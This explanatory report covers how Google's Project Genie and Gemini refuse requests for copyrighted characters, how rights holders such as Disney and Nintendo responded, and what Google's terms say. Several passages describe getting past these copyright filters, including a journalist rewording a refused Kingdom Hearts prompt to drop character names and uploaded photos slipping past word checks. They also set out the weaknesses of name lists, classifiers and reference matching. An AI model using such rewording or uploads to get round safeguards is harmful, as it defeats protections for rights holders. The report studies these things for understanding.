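The two *Kingdom Hearts* attempts come closest to a controlled comparison, because Peters kept the scenario and removed the names. But it's hard to say which words got the first prompt refused. It named four characters and also asked for a world full of "Disney characters", so the company's name alone could have been enough. Peters doesn't say whether he kept the word "Disney" in the second prompt.

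Copyright is the most likely reason for both *Kingdom Hearts* refusals, but Peters doesn't quote the message he got for either, and other explanations are possible. Google's help page for the app mentions precautions to protect minors, and Peters's prompt described a teenager, but the app had already drawn the teenager in the preview. A world can also fail because too many people are using the app, but Peters writes that it "blocked" him, which doesn't sound like a busy server. Bellan couldn't get anything like Disney's work out of the app either, which also suggests copyright was the reason.

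The *Super Mario 64* refusal is clearer because the message Peters received attributed it to the "interests of third-party content providers". This is the only Project Genie refusal whose wording anyone has published, and the strongest evidence that Google had a safeguard specifically to protect rights holders.

The simplest explanation for that refusal is that Google began blocking Mario after Peters made his first Mario world, perhaps because he had asked about Nintendo's characters. Chance could also have played a part, since the image model draws a new picture each time and a check might pass one Mario and stop the next. But Peters says the app "stopped letting" him make these worlds, which suggests more than one failed attempt.

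Reports of wider blocking are based on the same incident. Creative Bloq wrote that Google seemed to have blocked "some IPs" since launch, but its only example is Mario, and IGN cites The Verge as its source for the Mario block. Neither outlet says whether Link or *Metroid Prime* still worked.

### Did the app check more than once?

The two *Kingdom Hearts* attempts seem to have failed at different points, so the app probably checks a request more than once, though Google hasn't confirmed this.

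On this reading, a text check blocked the first version because it contained names. The second version passed because it had none of those names, and Nano Banana Pro drew the preview. When Peters then asked for the world, another check blocked it. That check may have detected Donald and Goofy in the picture.

It could also have worked on text. If one of Google's models described the preview in words before Genie 3 started, the description might well include "Donald Duck", and a simple list of names would then catch the character it had missed in Peters's own prompt.

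Google's other image tools check prompts and finished images separately. According to Google Cloud, the model may decline a request, or a filter may block either the prompt or the finished image. Many filter categories have separate error codes for prompts and images. Google's *Method*, a reference page for developers who use Gemini, also lists feedback on the prompt separately from feedback on each result. Project Genie may not use the same system, but similar checks would be an obvious choice because its previews come from one of Google's image models.

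The error codes don't show how Google blocks characters. Google Cloud's table of categories includes celebrities, hate, violence and personal information, but has no entry for copyright or fictional characters. Character blocks might come under "Other", or Google might handle them in a separate system.

Nintendo's characters most likely got through because Google had set the later check to look for Disney's characters and hadn't yet included Nintendo's. Peters may have left names out of his prompts for those worlds, avoiding a text check that might have stopped the word "Link". But that wouldn't explain how the characters passed the later check, which should have been able to recognise a Link lookalike if it could recognise a Donald lookalike.

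### Google's answer, and the claim that there were no guardrails

When Peters asked why he could make worlds with Nintendo characters, Diego Rivas of Google DeepMind said the prototype was "designed to follow prompts a user provides". He added that Google was "monitoring closely and listening to user feedback".

The first part of this answer fits the Zelda world but not *Kingdom Hearts*, where the app didn't follow Peters's prompt. In the remarks Peters quotes, Rivas didn't explain the difference. Nintendo Life writes that Peters asked why the app would copy Nintendo but not Disney, but in his own account, Peters asked only about Nintendo.

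The second part fits the Mario block quite well. If Google adds restrictions after seeing what people make, the first users to try a character will often succeed. Peters expected more such restrictions and wrote that he couldn't imagine Nintendo being happy with his worlds.

ScreenHub gave a very different account on 2 February. It first wrote that Project Genie "appears" to have no specific guardrails against copyrighted material. Later in the article, it stated this as fact and listed it among several limitations that it said Google had outlined. But the limitations it quoted from Google concern poor control and unrealistic worlds. Rivas and colleagues didn't announce at launch that the app lacked copyright safeguards.

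ScreenHub was wrong about this. The Mario message had appeared four days earlier, and it almost certainly came from a copyright safeguard. ScreenHub relied on users' clips, which don't show refusals.

ScreenHub had good reason to think Project Genie's copyright safeguards were weak. At launch, they blocked *Kingdom Hearts* but let through some of the most famous characters in video games. People were posting clips of Sega's Shadow, as well as Link and Mario.

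### Disney characters in Gemini and Nano Banana

About two weeks after the launch, reporters noticed similar refusals in Google's Gemini app, a chatbot that makes images with the Nano Banana models. Disney had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025. ARY News' *Google blocks Disney-related prompts on Gemini and Nano Banana tools* (2026) reported on 13 February that Google's tools were rejecting prompts for Disney characters, and credited the trade publication Deadline with the discovery.

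The refusal cited "concerns from third-party content providers". Project Genie's message to Peters used the same phrase, but with "interests" instead of "concerns". The two products may therefore share a safeguard, or at least a standard explanation for refusals. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, got the Gemini message when it tried its own prompt.

Test results varied on how much Google had blocked. Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* reports that Gemini refused both explicit and subtle requests for Disney characters but still drew Shrek, who belongs to DreamWorks and NBCUniversal.

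In *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise*, Haughton found that Gemini refused to draw Elsa, Bambi, Darth Vader, Spider-Man and Moana, but drew Mickey Mouse, Minnie Mouse and Donald Duck, in Disney parks and in Disney's official style. Haughton noticed that characters from brands Disney had acquired, such as Marvel and Star Wars, seemed particularly hard to generate, but couldn't explain the pattern.

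An incomplete list of blocked characters is a simpler explanation than the characters' age, which doesn't fit the results very well. Google might have decided to allow Mickey and Minnie because the copyright in their earliest cartoons expired in the United States in 2024. But Donald, who first appeared in 1934 and is still under copyright there, also got through, while Bambi, a film character from 1942, was refused.

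A single refusal doesn't establish much about which characters Google blocks. In January, Project Genie refused a prompt from Peters that named Donald, but Gemini drew him in February. Google may have used different blocklists in the two products, or Project Genie may have refused the prompt because it also included "Disney" or "Jack Skellington".

TechRadar's *Disney just shut down AI image prompts for its characters* mentions users who still got a toy version of Buzz Lightyear by starting from an uploaded photo. That example and Haughton's results contradict the article's opening claim that the supply of Disney images was cut off "entirely". An upload can get past a service that checks words more strictly than pictures. Project Genie also accepts uploads, but nobody has published a comparison of how it treats named and uploaded characters.

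### Did the blocking follow complaints?

Disney's complaint probably explains why Google's image tools began to refuse Disney characters some weeks later. Gemini did not refuse Shrek, who is about as recognisable as Disney's Elsa but belongs to another company. If Google had tightened its rules for all famous characters, Gemini should have refused him too. None of the articles about the Disney block mentions a complaint to Google about Shrek. He is only one character, though, and a few more from other studios would have made the comparison much stronger.

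Google didn't act immediately after Disney sent its letter. Android Authority could still make Disney images on 13 and 23 December. Google may have needed time to build the block, or the two companies may have been negotiating.

Disney's licensing deal with OpenAI is another possible reason. The deal became public on 11 December and lets OpenAI's tools generate more than 250 Disney characters. Android Authority describes those rights as exclusive. Google may have worried more about Disney's characters once a competitor had a licence for them. The letter and the deal came so close together that their effects can't be told apart by date.

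The refusals in Project Genie fit this sequence. When the app opened on 29 January, about seven weeks after the letter, Peters and Bellan both had trouble with Disney material, while Nintendo's characters got through.

The Mario block is harder to attribute to a complaint. Nintendo Life wondered whether Nintendo's lawyers had already contacted Google, but it offered no evidence. Peters, a journalist, had made Mario worlds and asked Google about Nintendo's characters, and his question may have prompted the block without any demand from Nintendo. Either way, Google seems to have acted after someone pointed out the problem.

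Some of Google's other copyright tools also depend on the owner to act. In a statement to Ars Technica, quoted by Android Authority, Google pointed to Google-Extended and to Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copies of a rights holder's material in uploaded videos. Website owners have to set Google-Extended, and rights holders have to supply the material that Content ID looks for. A similar approach to characters would protect Disney well but do much less for a small studio that had never contacted Google.

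A better test would try the same characters from several owners every week and compare the results with the dates of known complaints, but nobody seems to have published one.

### How character filters work, and how they fail

Google hasn't said which methods it uses to recognise characters in Project Genie, but the common ones have well-known weaknesses.

The simplest safeguard is a list of forbidden names. Before the image model starts, a program searches the prompt for names such as "Mario" and refuses the request if it finds one. The list is fast to check and easy to update after a complaint, but it misses descriptions, nicknames and uploaded pictures. It can also block innocent prompts, because names such as Link, Shadow, Cloud and Goofy are ordinary English words. A crude list that included "Cloud" would refuse a prompt for a cloud over a hillside. Longer entries such as "Cloud Strife"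 block fewer innocent prompts but miss more requests for the character.

A language model can do better by reading the whole prompt and judging what the user wants. It can tell the word "cloud" from the character Cloud, and might recognise a description of Sora from *Kingdom Hearts*. It can also rewrite the prompt to describe a more general figure. He and colleagues tested image generators and found that rewriting alone wasn't enough. It worked better with a negative prompt, text describing what the image model should avoid. A description of an original hero can easily resemble an existing character, so a cautious language model will also refuse some people who have never heard of that character.

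Another approach is to check the picture with an image classifier, a model that assigns labels to images. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes a classifier with 4 billion parameters that gives real or AI-made images a safety label for each policy. Google built it to detect harmful content rather than copyright violations, but a character classifier could work in a similar way. It might score how likely each preview is to show Mario, and the service would refuse any preview that scored above a chosen threshold.

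Lowering a classifier's threshold blocks more copies of Mario, but also more original plumber characters. Suppose users request 10,000 worlds in a day and 500 of them contain a protected character. A classifier that catches 90% of those blocks 450 and misses 50. If it also wrongly blocks 2% of the other 9,500, it refuses 190 innocent worlds, or about 30% of the day's 640 refusals. These numbers are invented, but when most requests are innocent, even a low error rate can make a large share of refusals mistaken.

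A moving world makes this harder, because a character may walk in halfway through. If the service checks one frame a second, it makes 60 checks in a one-minute visit. Even if each check has only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during an innocent visit is

1 − 0.999^60 ≈ 5.8%,

if the errors are independent. In practice neighbouring frames look alike, so errors would tend to come in runs and affect fewer visits. But stopping a world halfway through is more annoying than refusing a prompt, and a service might reasonably accept more missed characters to avoid it.

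Reference-image comparison measures how closely each new image resembles official pictures supplied by the rights holder. A strict comparison finds copies of those pictures but misses Mario in a new pose. A looser one can find the new pose but may also block a different character drawn in the same style. Resemblance also doesn't show whether a user has permission, so the system might refuse Nintendo's own artists unless Google made an exception for them.

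The remaining method is to remove Mario from the training data. Only this method would leave the model itself unable to draw him well. It is also the slowest, because a company can't retrain a large model every time a rights holder complains. Finding all the pictures is difficult too, because Mario appears on T-shirts, in the background of holiday photos and in videos whose captions never mention him. Even if the company removed them all, a user could still upload a picture of him for the model to animate. Removing the pictures would also affect people with lawful uses for the character, including Nintendo.

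Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* covers a version of one of the models behind Genie 4. According to the card, Google used varied AI-written captions before training to help the model represent many concepts accurately. The captions aren't a copyright measure and could even help a model learn a character. Google added "advanced production filters" after training, but the card doesn't explain what they detect.

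### Refusals of lawful requests

Nobody has measured how often Project Genie blocks worlds that users have the right to make. Complaints about Google's other products show how this can happen.

Google has a separate copyright check for its language models. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* says customers can't adjust the protection against what it calls "Copyrighted Content (Recitation)". In *Encountering the finishReason*, a post on a Google developer forum, a customer complains that this filter kept stopping a system that reads text from scanned documents, even though the customer had the rights to the documents and had told the model so in the prompt. Presumably the filter could recognise familiar text but had no way to check whether the customer had a licence to use it.

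Refusals can also look almost random to the user. In *Nano Banana Pro in Flow*, a paying user of Google's filmmaking tool Flow reports that from 15 July 2026 the tool refused ordinary portraits as possible policy violations. It allowed a smiling woman, but not a smiling woman holding a notebook or a farmer in a wheat field. This is one person's report about a general policy filter, so it isn't direct evidence about characters. But Nano Banana Pro also generated Project Genie's previews at launch, and a user who got a similar refusal there could easily mistake it for a copyright block.

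Google's help page for Project Genie does little to clarify the cause. It warns that "certain queries might not be generated" and asks users to send feedback if the app blocks them unexpectedly. Its examples of why a world may fail don't include copyright, although the page does mention Google's general policy on prohibited uses.

### Safeguards in Genie 4

Google has said little about characters in Genie 4. Google DeepMind writes that the model has "strict safety guardrails" consistent with its policies for other models. It tested Genie 4 internally for "harmful or malicious content" and gave it to selected testers before the wider release. Its description of these measures doesn't mention copyright or fictional characters. Google hasn't said whether Genie 4 has the same Disney blocks as Gemini. If it does, Elsa should be hard to get in Genie 4 as well.

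Checking is also harder in the new version. In Peters's *Kingdom Hearts* test, the app had a finished preview to inspect before it made the world, but a character added during a Genie 4 visit has no preview. The app can check the typed instruction, which may describe the character without naming it, or check the frames as the model makes them, but checking the frames wouldn't detect an imitated voice.

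Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged part of this difficulty when it announced Genie 3, writing that the model's open-ended, real-time nature would "introduce new challenges for safety and responsibility" and that a team responsible for such risks had worked on them. It didn't describe the resulting safeguards in detail.

Nobody appears to have repeated Peters's attempts with Genie 4, so it isn't known whether Google kept the Mario block or extended it to Link and Shadow.

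## What do Google's terms say about other people's characters?

Google bans Project Genie users from infringing anyone's copyright, but none of the rules that apply to the app mentions fictional characters. Whether a world featuring Nintendo's Link breaks the rules therefore depends mostly on copyright law. Google leaves users responsible for the pictures they upload, and it almost certainly won't defend a subscriber if Nintendo sues them over a world.

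### Which documents apply

Project Genie is part of Google Labs, which hosts Google's experimental products. Labs appears in Google's *List of services & service-specific additional terms*, so the general Terms of Service cover it. Google (2026) requires users to follow those terms and any extra terms and policies for a particular service. If the general and extra terms conflict, the extra terms apply. Google doesn't seem to have written extra terms for Project Genie alone.

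The main additional document is Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers many of its AI products. Google also explains its rules on the Project Genie help page and in the Labs FAQ. Both are closer to guidance than to a contract.

| Document | Version in January 2026 | Version in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of Service | 22 May 2024 | 30 July 2026 |
| Prohibited Use Policy | 17 December 2024 | 17 December 2024 |
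| Project Genie help page | Undated | Undated, edited since January |
| Labs FAQ | Undated | Undated |

Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) stopped applying on 22 May 2024, except to business partners whose signed agreements refer to them. Google began covering generative AI in its main terms that day, so ordinary users never had to accept the additional terms for Project Genie.

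The July 2026 update to Google's terms changed little about the use of other people's characters. Google's *Learn more about our updated Terms of Service* (2026), an email to users, mentions new disclaimers about AI output but no new copyright rules. The terms Google (2024) published for France already had the same rules on infringement, uploads and ownership of output as the current US terms. Those rules almost certainly applied to American users when Project Genie opened.

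The help page's exact wording on launch day is uncertain. It now covers Street View, so Google has edited it since January.

### What the rules ban

Google's Terms of Service require users to respect other people's intellectual property, including copyright and trademarks. The terms also prohibit using Google's services, "including the content they provide", to violate anyone's legal rights. The quoted phrase extends this ban to generated worlds and videos.

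The Prohibited Use Policy bans "generating or distributing" content that violates intellectual property rights, so a user could break it by making an infringing world without showing it to anyone.

But these rules only ban infringement, so if a court decided that a Link parody was fair use, its maker wouldn't have broken them. Google's 2024 terms for Product Studio, a tool for making product pictures, were stricter. They barred users from submitting prompts that generate other people's trademarks or copyrighted content, and gave "logos, products or characters" as examples. A shop owner could apply that rule without knowing anything about fair use.

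Labs has also been more specific about music than about characters. In mid-2026, its FAQ still covered MusicFX, a music generator, and Google explained that the tool refused some prompts naming artists, to protect their voices and styles. The FAQ had no similar sentence about Mario or any other character.

On the Project Genie help page, Google prohibits "knowingly generating harmful, illegal, or inappropriate content" and refers users to the Prohibited Use Policy for details. The word "knowingly" could help someone whose original plumber character unintentionally resembles Mario. It is less clear whether it would help someone who deliberately asks for Mario but believes that fan art is legal. The Prohibited Use Policy's rule on intellectual property doesn't include the word "knowingly", and the help page's wording probably wouldn't exempt a user from that rule.

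Rivas and colleagues didn't mention copyrighted characters in the launch post. They invited users to upload images and build on each other's worlds but didn't remind them to check who owned the material.

Google's Prohibited Use Policy also bans attempts to bypass the company's safeguards, such as manipulating a model to break the rules. Rewording a refused prompt to get the same characters, as Jay Peters did with *Kingdom Hearts*, might count as a bypass. Google hasn't suggested that he did anything wrong, and the policy allows educational, documentary, scientific and artistic exceptions, which might cover a journalist's test. But an exception would only excuse someone from Google's policy. Google's *Frequently asked copyright questions* says the company can't grant permission to use somebody else's images.

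### Uploads and ownership of the output

Google asks anyone who uploads content to make sure they have "the necessary rights" to it. So a subscriber who uploads official artwork of Link is responsible for having permission. The app may accept the picture even without permission, but Google doesn't promise that content that passes its checks is lawful.

Under its terms, Google "won't claim ownership" of original content that users generate. 9to5Google's *Google updates Terms of Service for 2024* (2024) repeats Google's example: if Gemini writes a poem, the user can publish it in a book without a licence from Google.

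This promise is less generous than it may sound. A user who makes a video of Link doesn't need Google's permission to publish it, but may well need Nintendo's. Google also doesn't promise that the user owns the video. In the United States, copyright protects only what a human author contributes, which may be very little if the user typed one sentence and walked around for a minute. The promise applies to "original content", a term that doesn't fit a copy of Link well, although Google has no claim to Link anyway.

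### What can happen after a breach

Google's terms say it can remove content that infringes someone else's copyright. It can also suspend a user's access or delete their Google Account after a serious or repeated breach. A user whose account is deleted could lose their email and photos as well as access to Project Genie.

Users have some protections. Google promises advance notice and a chance to fix the problem when this is "reasonably possible", but it can skip both if waiting would cause harm or legal liability. Users can appeal a suspension. In its Labs FAQ, as of late November 2026, Google mentions suspension only for repeated violations.

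Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, according to its help page on enforcement, which has the same title as its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. The page's examples include fraud, attempts to get round safety protections and the use of someone's image without consent. Copyright isn't among them, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that Google relies more on complaints from rights holders.

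Google says it closes the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". It defines a repeat infringer as someone whose content attracts several copyright complaints within a certain period. Even one complaint can lead to a warning or restrictions. A complaint doesn't count if the rights holder withdraws it or the user files a valid counter-notice.

### Reporting a world to Google

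A rights holder can start a complaint inside the app by opening the "More" menu at the top right and clicking "Report legal issue", which leads to Google's general form for legal complaints. The form asks which product the complaint concerns, and Google tells people to click "See more products" and then "Other", so Project Genie apparently had no entry as of October 2026. *Report a problem or send general feedback*, Google's help page for the filmmaking tool Flow, lists the same steps, so Google probably didn't design them specifically for Project Genie.

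Nintendo wouldn't need an Ultra subscription to complain, because the form is also available from Google's *Report Content for Legal Reasons*. Anyone using it has to:

- choose the product and the reason for the complaint
- give the specific web address of the content, since a link to a site's home page isn't enough
- explain what is unlawful about it and provide enough background for Google to judge
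- file a separate notice for each Google product where the content appears.

Someone making a copyright complaint also states on the form whether they own the copyright or represent the owner, and which work the content infringes. Google's *Copyright Help Center* lists a postal address, phone number and email address for rights holders who don't want to use the form.

Google's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* page warns that someone who materially misrepresents an infringement in a takedown notice could owe damages and legal fees. It mentions a company that agreed to pay over $100,000 after trying to remove material protected by fair use. Google may also send notices to Lumen, a nonprofit that publishes them with some personal details removed. If the user files a counter-notice, Google may restore the content unless the complainant shows within 10 days that they have filed a claim in court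 or with the US Copyright Office's claims board.

The form works much better for some kinds of Project Genie worlds than for others. During a private visit, Nintendo can't see the world and has no public address to report. Google may still have the prompts and output in the user's history, but Nintendo would have to learn about them some other way.

A gallery entry is a better fit because it is on Google's own site and, according to the help page, even people without access to Project Genie can view it. Google could remove an entry after a complaint, but it hasn't explained whether each entry has its own address or whether removal also affects remixes that other users have already made.

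A complaint about a posted video should go to the site that hosts it. YouTube has its own terms and copyright centre, even though Google owns it. Google can't remove a clip from X, and advises contacting the website's owner. Removing the clip from either site would leave the world's prompts in Project Genie.

The app's other reporting button, "Flag output", is even less useful to Nintendo. It is for offensive material, and its instructions begin with opening an existing project, so it seems meant for users reporting their own results. The Gemini chatbot, however, has a "Report legal issue" option in a menu below each response, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. That at least connects a complaint to a particular output.

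None of these routes lets a rights holder ask for a character to be blocked in every future world. The form covers specific content, and Google doesn't promise in its terms that a successful complaint about one depiction of Link will stop the app from generating the character again.

### Would Google defend a user against a copyright claim?

Google promises some customers an indemnity, meaning it will cover certain legal claims against them. Google Cloud, its business computing division, announced in 2023 that the indemnity would include copyright claims over both the training data and the output of its generative AI products.

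The promise almost certainly doesn't extend to Project Genie. Google Cloud (2026) updated its list of covered services on 20 January 2026, nine days before the app opened. The list covered the Vertex AI API, a service for developers, when used with generally available versions of Codey, Gemini, Imagen, PaLM and Veo. Genie wasn't among those models, and the list still had the same five in June. Project Genie does use Gemini, but subscribers get it through an experimental consumer app, not the Vertex AI API. Google also didn't offer Project Genie to people on the business version of Ultra.

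Even the business promise probably wouldn't protect someone who deliberately asked for Link. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the promise doesn't apply when customers "intentionally create or use generated output to infringe" other people's rights.

Project Genie users get Google's ordinary consumer terms, which provide its services "as is" and disclaim any warranty of non-infringement, so Google doesn't promise that a world will be free of other people's copyrighted material. Google also limits what a user can claim from it to $200 or the fees paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For a user who paid the full launch price of $250 a month for a year of Ultra, that limit would be $3,000. Google warns in its copyright FAQ that statutory damages, which a US court can award without proof of the exact loss, can reach $150,000 for each work infringed.

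The $3,000 limit on claims against Google applies only to the user. Nintendo isn't a party to the agreement, so it could sue Google for more. For the same reason, it couldn't sue a subscriber simply for breaking Google's terms.

Business users, unlike ordinary consumers, must indemnify Google if their unlawful use of a service leads someone else to take legal action against the company. A freelance designer who used a personal subscription to make a world featuring Nintendo's Link for a client might find it hard to argue that this was consumer use.

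### A Link world, from upload to posted video

Suppose a subscriber uploads a screenshot from *Breath of the Wild*, makes a world from it, walks Link around for a minute and posts the video on YouTube.

Google's terms require a user to have the rights to a screenshot from a Nintendo game before she uploads it. Owning the game doesn't give her those rights, so uploading the screenshot breaks the terms unless copyright law allows the use. If the world she generates infringes Nintendo's copyright, she breaks the Prohibited Use Policy by generating it and again by distributing a video of it. She also mustn't present the video as human-made animation.

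Google gets a free, worldwide licence to store, copy and modify a user's content, including to develop new technology. If she shares her world publicly, Google may also display it and use it in promotion. But the licence covers only rights that belong to her, so she can't give Google permission to put Nintendo's Link in an advertisement.

Google also keeps a record of what she did. By default, Google's *Privacy Notice* for Labs allows it to store her history for up to 18 months and use her interactions and output to improve its AI models. Human reviewers may look at this data after Google disconnects it from her account. She can turn the history off, but Google still keeps new activity for up to 72 hours. If she deletes her history later, anything reviewers have already examined can remain for up to 18 months.

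## What did rights holders say and do?

The owners of Link, Mario and Shadow the Hedgehog seem to have said nothing publicly about Project Genie. Somebody had a few early clips removed, but no report names the company. Disney's dispute with Google is much better documented, but it began seven weeks before the app opened and concerned Google's other AI tools. Take-Two, which owns *Grand Theft Auto*, commented on Project Genie, but about business rather than copyright.

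### Nintendo, Sega and Square Enix

IGN asked Nintendo for comment on 30 January, the day after the launch, according to Phillips. Nintendo doesn't appear to have replied publicly. When Nintendo Life updated its article a few days later, it added news about Nintendo's share price but no statement from the company.

Nintendo's most relevant statement is older, from 5 October 2025, when it wrote on X that it would "take necessary actions against infringement" of its intellectual property, whether or not generative AI was involved. According to PC Gamer's *Nintendo has not had any contact with the Japanese government*, the company was responding to Satoshi Asano, a Japanese politician who had claimed in a since-deleted post that Nintendo was lobbying over generative AI.

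The statement came almost four months before Project Genie opened, so it can't be about the app. Many people had expected a stronger one because OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 had just filled social media with Nintendo's characters. Peter Glagowski, writing for Nintendo Wire, concluded that Nintendo wasn't going after generative AI as a concept. He found only one other comment, from Doug Bowser, then president of Nintendo of America, who told the press that developers, not AI, make Nintendo's games special. Under this policy, Nintendo would treat a Genie copy of Link like any other copy and might see no need to announce it.

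None of the launch coverage quotes Sega about Shadow. Square Enix, which made *Kingdom Hearts* and owns Cloud Strife, seems to have said nothing about Project Genie either. HotHardware's *Disney Hits Google With Cease & Desist* mentions an earlier letter to OpenAI from Square Enix and other game and anime studios. This was probably the letter that CODA, a Japanese anti-piracy trade body, sent for its members in late October 2025, asking OpenAI to stop training on their works without permission. No similar letter to Google about Project Genie seems to have become public, though English-language reporters could easily have missed a statement in Japanese.

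Public silence is weak evidence that these companies didn't mind. Disney complained to Google privately for months before the press heard about it, and Nintendo or Sega could have done the same.

### The clips that disappeared

ScreenHub reported on 2 February that copyright holders were removing some Genie clips, while many others remained online. The article describes an "ongoing push to disable and remove" infringing material, but doesn't give a number or name a website or complainant. Nobody else seems to have reported the removals independently, and none of the articles about Project Genie reproduces a takedown notice.

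The report is still believable. Many of the clips were on X, which replaces a removed video with a message saying it has disabled the media after a report from the copyright owner. ScreenHub's use of the word "disable" suggests its reporter saw this message. The message doesn't name the owner, which would explain why the article doesn't either.

If so, the complaint could have come from a record company rather than Nintendo or Sega. Project Genie's worlds had no sound in January, so anyone who wanted music in a clip had to add it, and the complaint could have been about the song. The characters are a more likely reason, but only the notices could confirm it. They might be in the Lumen archive, if the website that received them shares its notices there.

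If ScreenHub is right, at least a few clips were removed within four days of the launch, when only subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan could make them.

### How Nintendo usually deals with copies

Nintendo has acted against a playable copy of *Super Mario 64* before. In March 2015 the programmer Roystan Ross released a free recreation of the game's first level, built in the Unity game engine and playable in a web browser. Within days Nintendo sent a copyright complaint, and the browser version went offline.

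Ross's version was a much better game than Jay Peters's Genie imitation, but it was much easier to remove. It was a finished program at a known address, so Nintendo could get it taken down through the host. Removing Peters's video wouldn't stop anyone from making another Mario world.

Nintendo was still sending takedown notices in November 2026, when Genie 4 reached Project Genie. Parker (2026), in *Nintendo’s Latest Volley Of DMCA Takedowns Wipes Over 200 Nintendo Switch Projects*, reports that Nintendo had more than 200 projects removed from the code-sharing site GitHub. They included firmware for modchips, which let a console run unauthorised software, and versions of Yuzu, a program for playing Switch games on a computer. Reporters can see who complained and about what because GitHub publishes the notices it receives, but nobody has been able to see this for the Genie clips.

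Nintendo's choice of targets may also help explain its silence about Genie. Modchips and emulators can let people play a whole Nintendo game without paying for it. Genie lets them walk around for a minute as a Link who responds slowly, which isn't much of a substitute for *Breath of the Wild*.

AI-assisted programming could be a more direct threat. In October, *The Vibe-Coders Have Come For Nintendo, And Obviously This Won’t End Well* (Parker, 2026) described ports of Nintendo games that people had made with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude. A port is a version of a game for another machine, so the player gets the real levels and rules that Peters's worlds lacked.

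### Disney's letter to Google

Disney sent Google its cease-and-desist letter on 10 December 2025. Axios' *Disney sends cease-and-desist to Google, alleging copyright infringement* (2025) is based on a copy of the letter, which Disney's attorney David Singer wrote.

Singer's main accusations were that Google had copied a large body of Disney's work to train its AI models, and that the finished models were giving consumers new copies of Disney's characters. He named Gemini, Veo, Imagen, Nano Banana, YouTube and Google Workspace, according to Jamie Lang, the editor of Cartoon Brew. Disney said simple prompts could produce characters from *Frozen*, *The Lion King* and *Moana*, and its lawyers included pictures of the results. Some carried the Gemini logo, which Disney thought falsely implied its approval.

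Singer called the infringement wilful. He argued that Google was making it worse by building its AI tools into products that more than a billion people use. He also wrote that Google had "refused to implement any technological measures" against infringement, although its competitors were using them.

That comparison had some support. The day after the letter, Android Authority's *Disney tells Google to stop using its characters in AI images* (2025) reported that ChatGPT refused to draw copyrighted characters, while Gemini readily drew Mickey Mouse, Black Panther and Darth Vader. It's harder to judge whether Google had "refused" to act, because the earlier discussions were private.

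According to TheWrap's *Disney Sends Cease and Desist Letter to Google Alleging Copyright Infringement* (2025), Disney's demands included measures to ensure that Google's services produced "no further outputs" infringing Disney's works. Disney also told Google to identify the works it had used for training.

Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, told CNBC that the company sent the letter because its talks with Google weren't making progress. "We felt we had no choice," he said, as quoted in heise online's *Generative AI*.

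Google answered that it had a "longstanding and mutually beneficial relationship" with Disney and would continue to engage with it. It also told Axios that it builds its AI with public data from the open web. Seven weeks later, Diego Rivas of Google DeepMind gave Peters much the same answer about Genie's training data.

None of these accounts mentions Genie among the services in the letter, and the public couldn't yet use Project Genie when Disney sent the letter. But the letter named Nano Banana, and a model from that family generated the app's previews at launch. Google therefore knew when it opened Project Genie that Disney objected to what Google's image models could generate.

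### The videos removed from YouTube

Google removed videos from YouTube within two days. Engadget's *Google pulls AI-generated videos of Disney characters from YouTube* cites reports in Variety and Deadline that dozens of AI-generated videos were gone by Friday, 12 December. The videos featured characters including Deadpool, Moana, Mickey Mouse and some from *Star Wars*.

*Google wipes Disney AI videos from YouTube following legal threat* (Gülen, 2025) reports that many of the videos came from Google's own video generator, Veo. Anyone who tried to watch one saw a notice that it was "no longer available due to a copyright claim by Disney". Disney therefore clearly made the complaint, but it is uncertain who complained about the Genie clips.

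Gizmodo's *Google Has Taken Down AI-Generated Content Following Disney’s Cease and Desist* suggests that the small number of removals reflects a fairly targeted effort. Google most likely removed videos that Disney had pointed out, rather than searching YouTube for every AI-generated video of Deadpool. The removals did not change the tools that had made the videos, and Gemini could still draw Disney's characters later that month.

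### The OpenAI licence and its end

Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year licensing deal on 11 December, the day after the letter. It would let Sora users make videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*. Disney also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and planned to show some of the users' videos on Disney+.

Gizmodo, citing Deadline, reports that Google received the letter before the deal became public. But Disney must have been negotiating with OpenAI for some time, so when it wrote to Google, it probably knew that a Google competitor was willing to make a deal for the characters.

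HotHardware saw this as a strategy by Disney to work with its preferred AI company and enforce its copyrights against the others. The timing fits, but Disney had already been pressing AI companies for months. It sued the image-generation company Midjourney in June 2025. That September, it sent a similar letter to Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, which then changed how it used Disney's material.

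The partnership with OpenAI ended within four months. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora and that the two companies were winding down the deal. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) attributes the decision to OpenAI's wish to simplify its product range, so a dispute over characters doesn't seem to have been the cause. The deal was entirely in stock warrants, which give their holder the right to buy shares, with no cash licensing fee.

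Disney has since found another AI partner, the software company Adobe. Manfredi (2026), in *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*, reported on 9 November that the two would work on generative models tailored to Disney's properties. The companies call these models "artist-led", which suggests that they are mainly for professional productions, whereas the OpenAI deal would have let any Sora user put Cinderella in a video.

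### Where Disney and Google stand now

As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have announced a settlement or a licence, and Disney doesn't appear to have sued Google. Google has met some of Disney's demands. It removed the YouTube videos, and by February Gemini was refusing requests for some of Disney's characters, which Haughton called "at least partial compliance". But Google hasn't published a list of the Disney works it used for training.

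In September, The Verge's article *Google needs Hollywood more than the studios need AI* reported that Google executives had been seeking studios' permission with offers built around the company's AI technology. Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery and Universal had not officially agreed to anything. The information came from unnamed sources who had spoken to the Los Angeles Times.

The trade publication MediaPost, also relying on the Los Angeles Times, reported that the right to generate content from a single character could cost around $40 million. At that rate, the 200 characters in the OpenAI deal would cost Google $8 billion, though a studio would presumably give a discount for so many.

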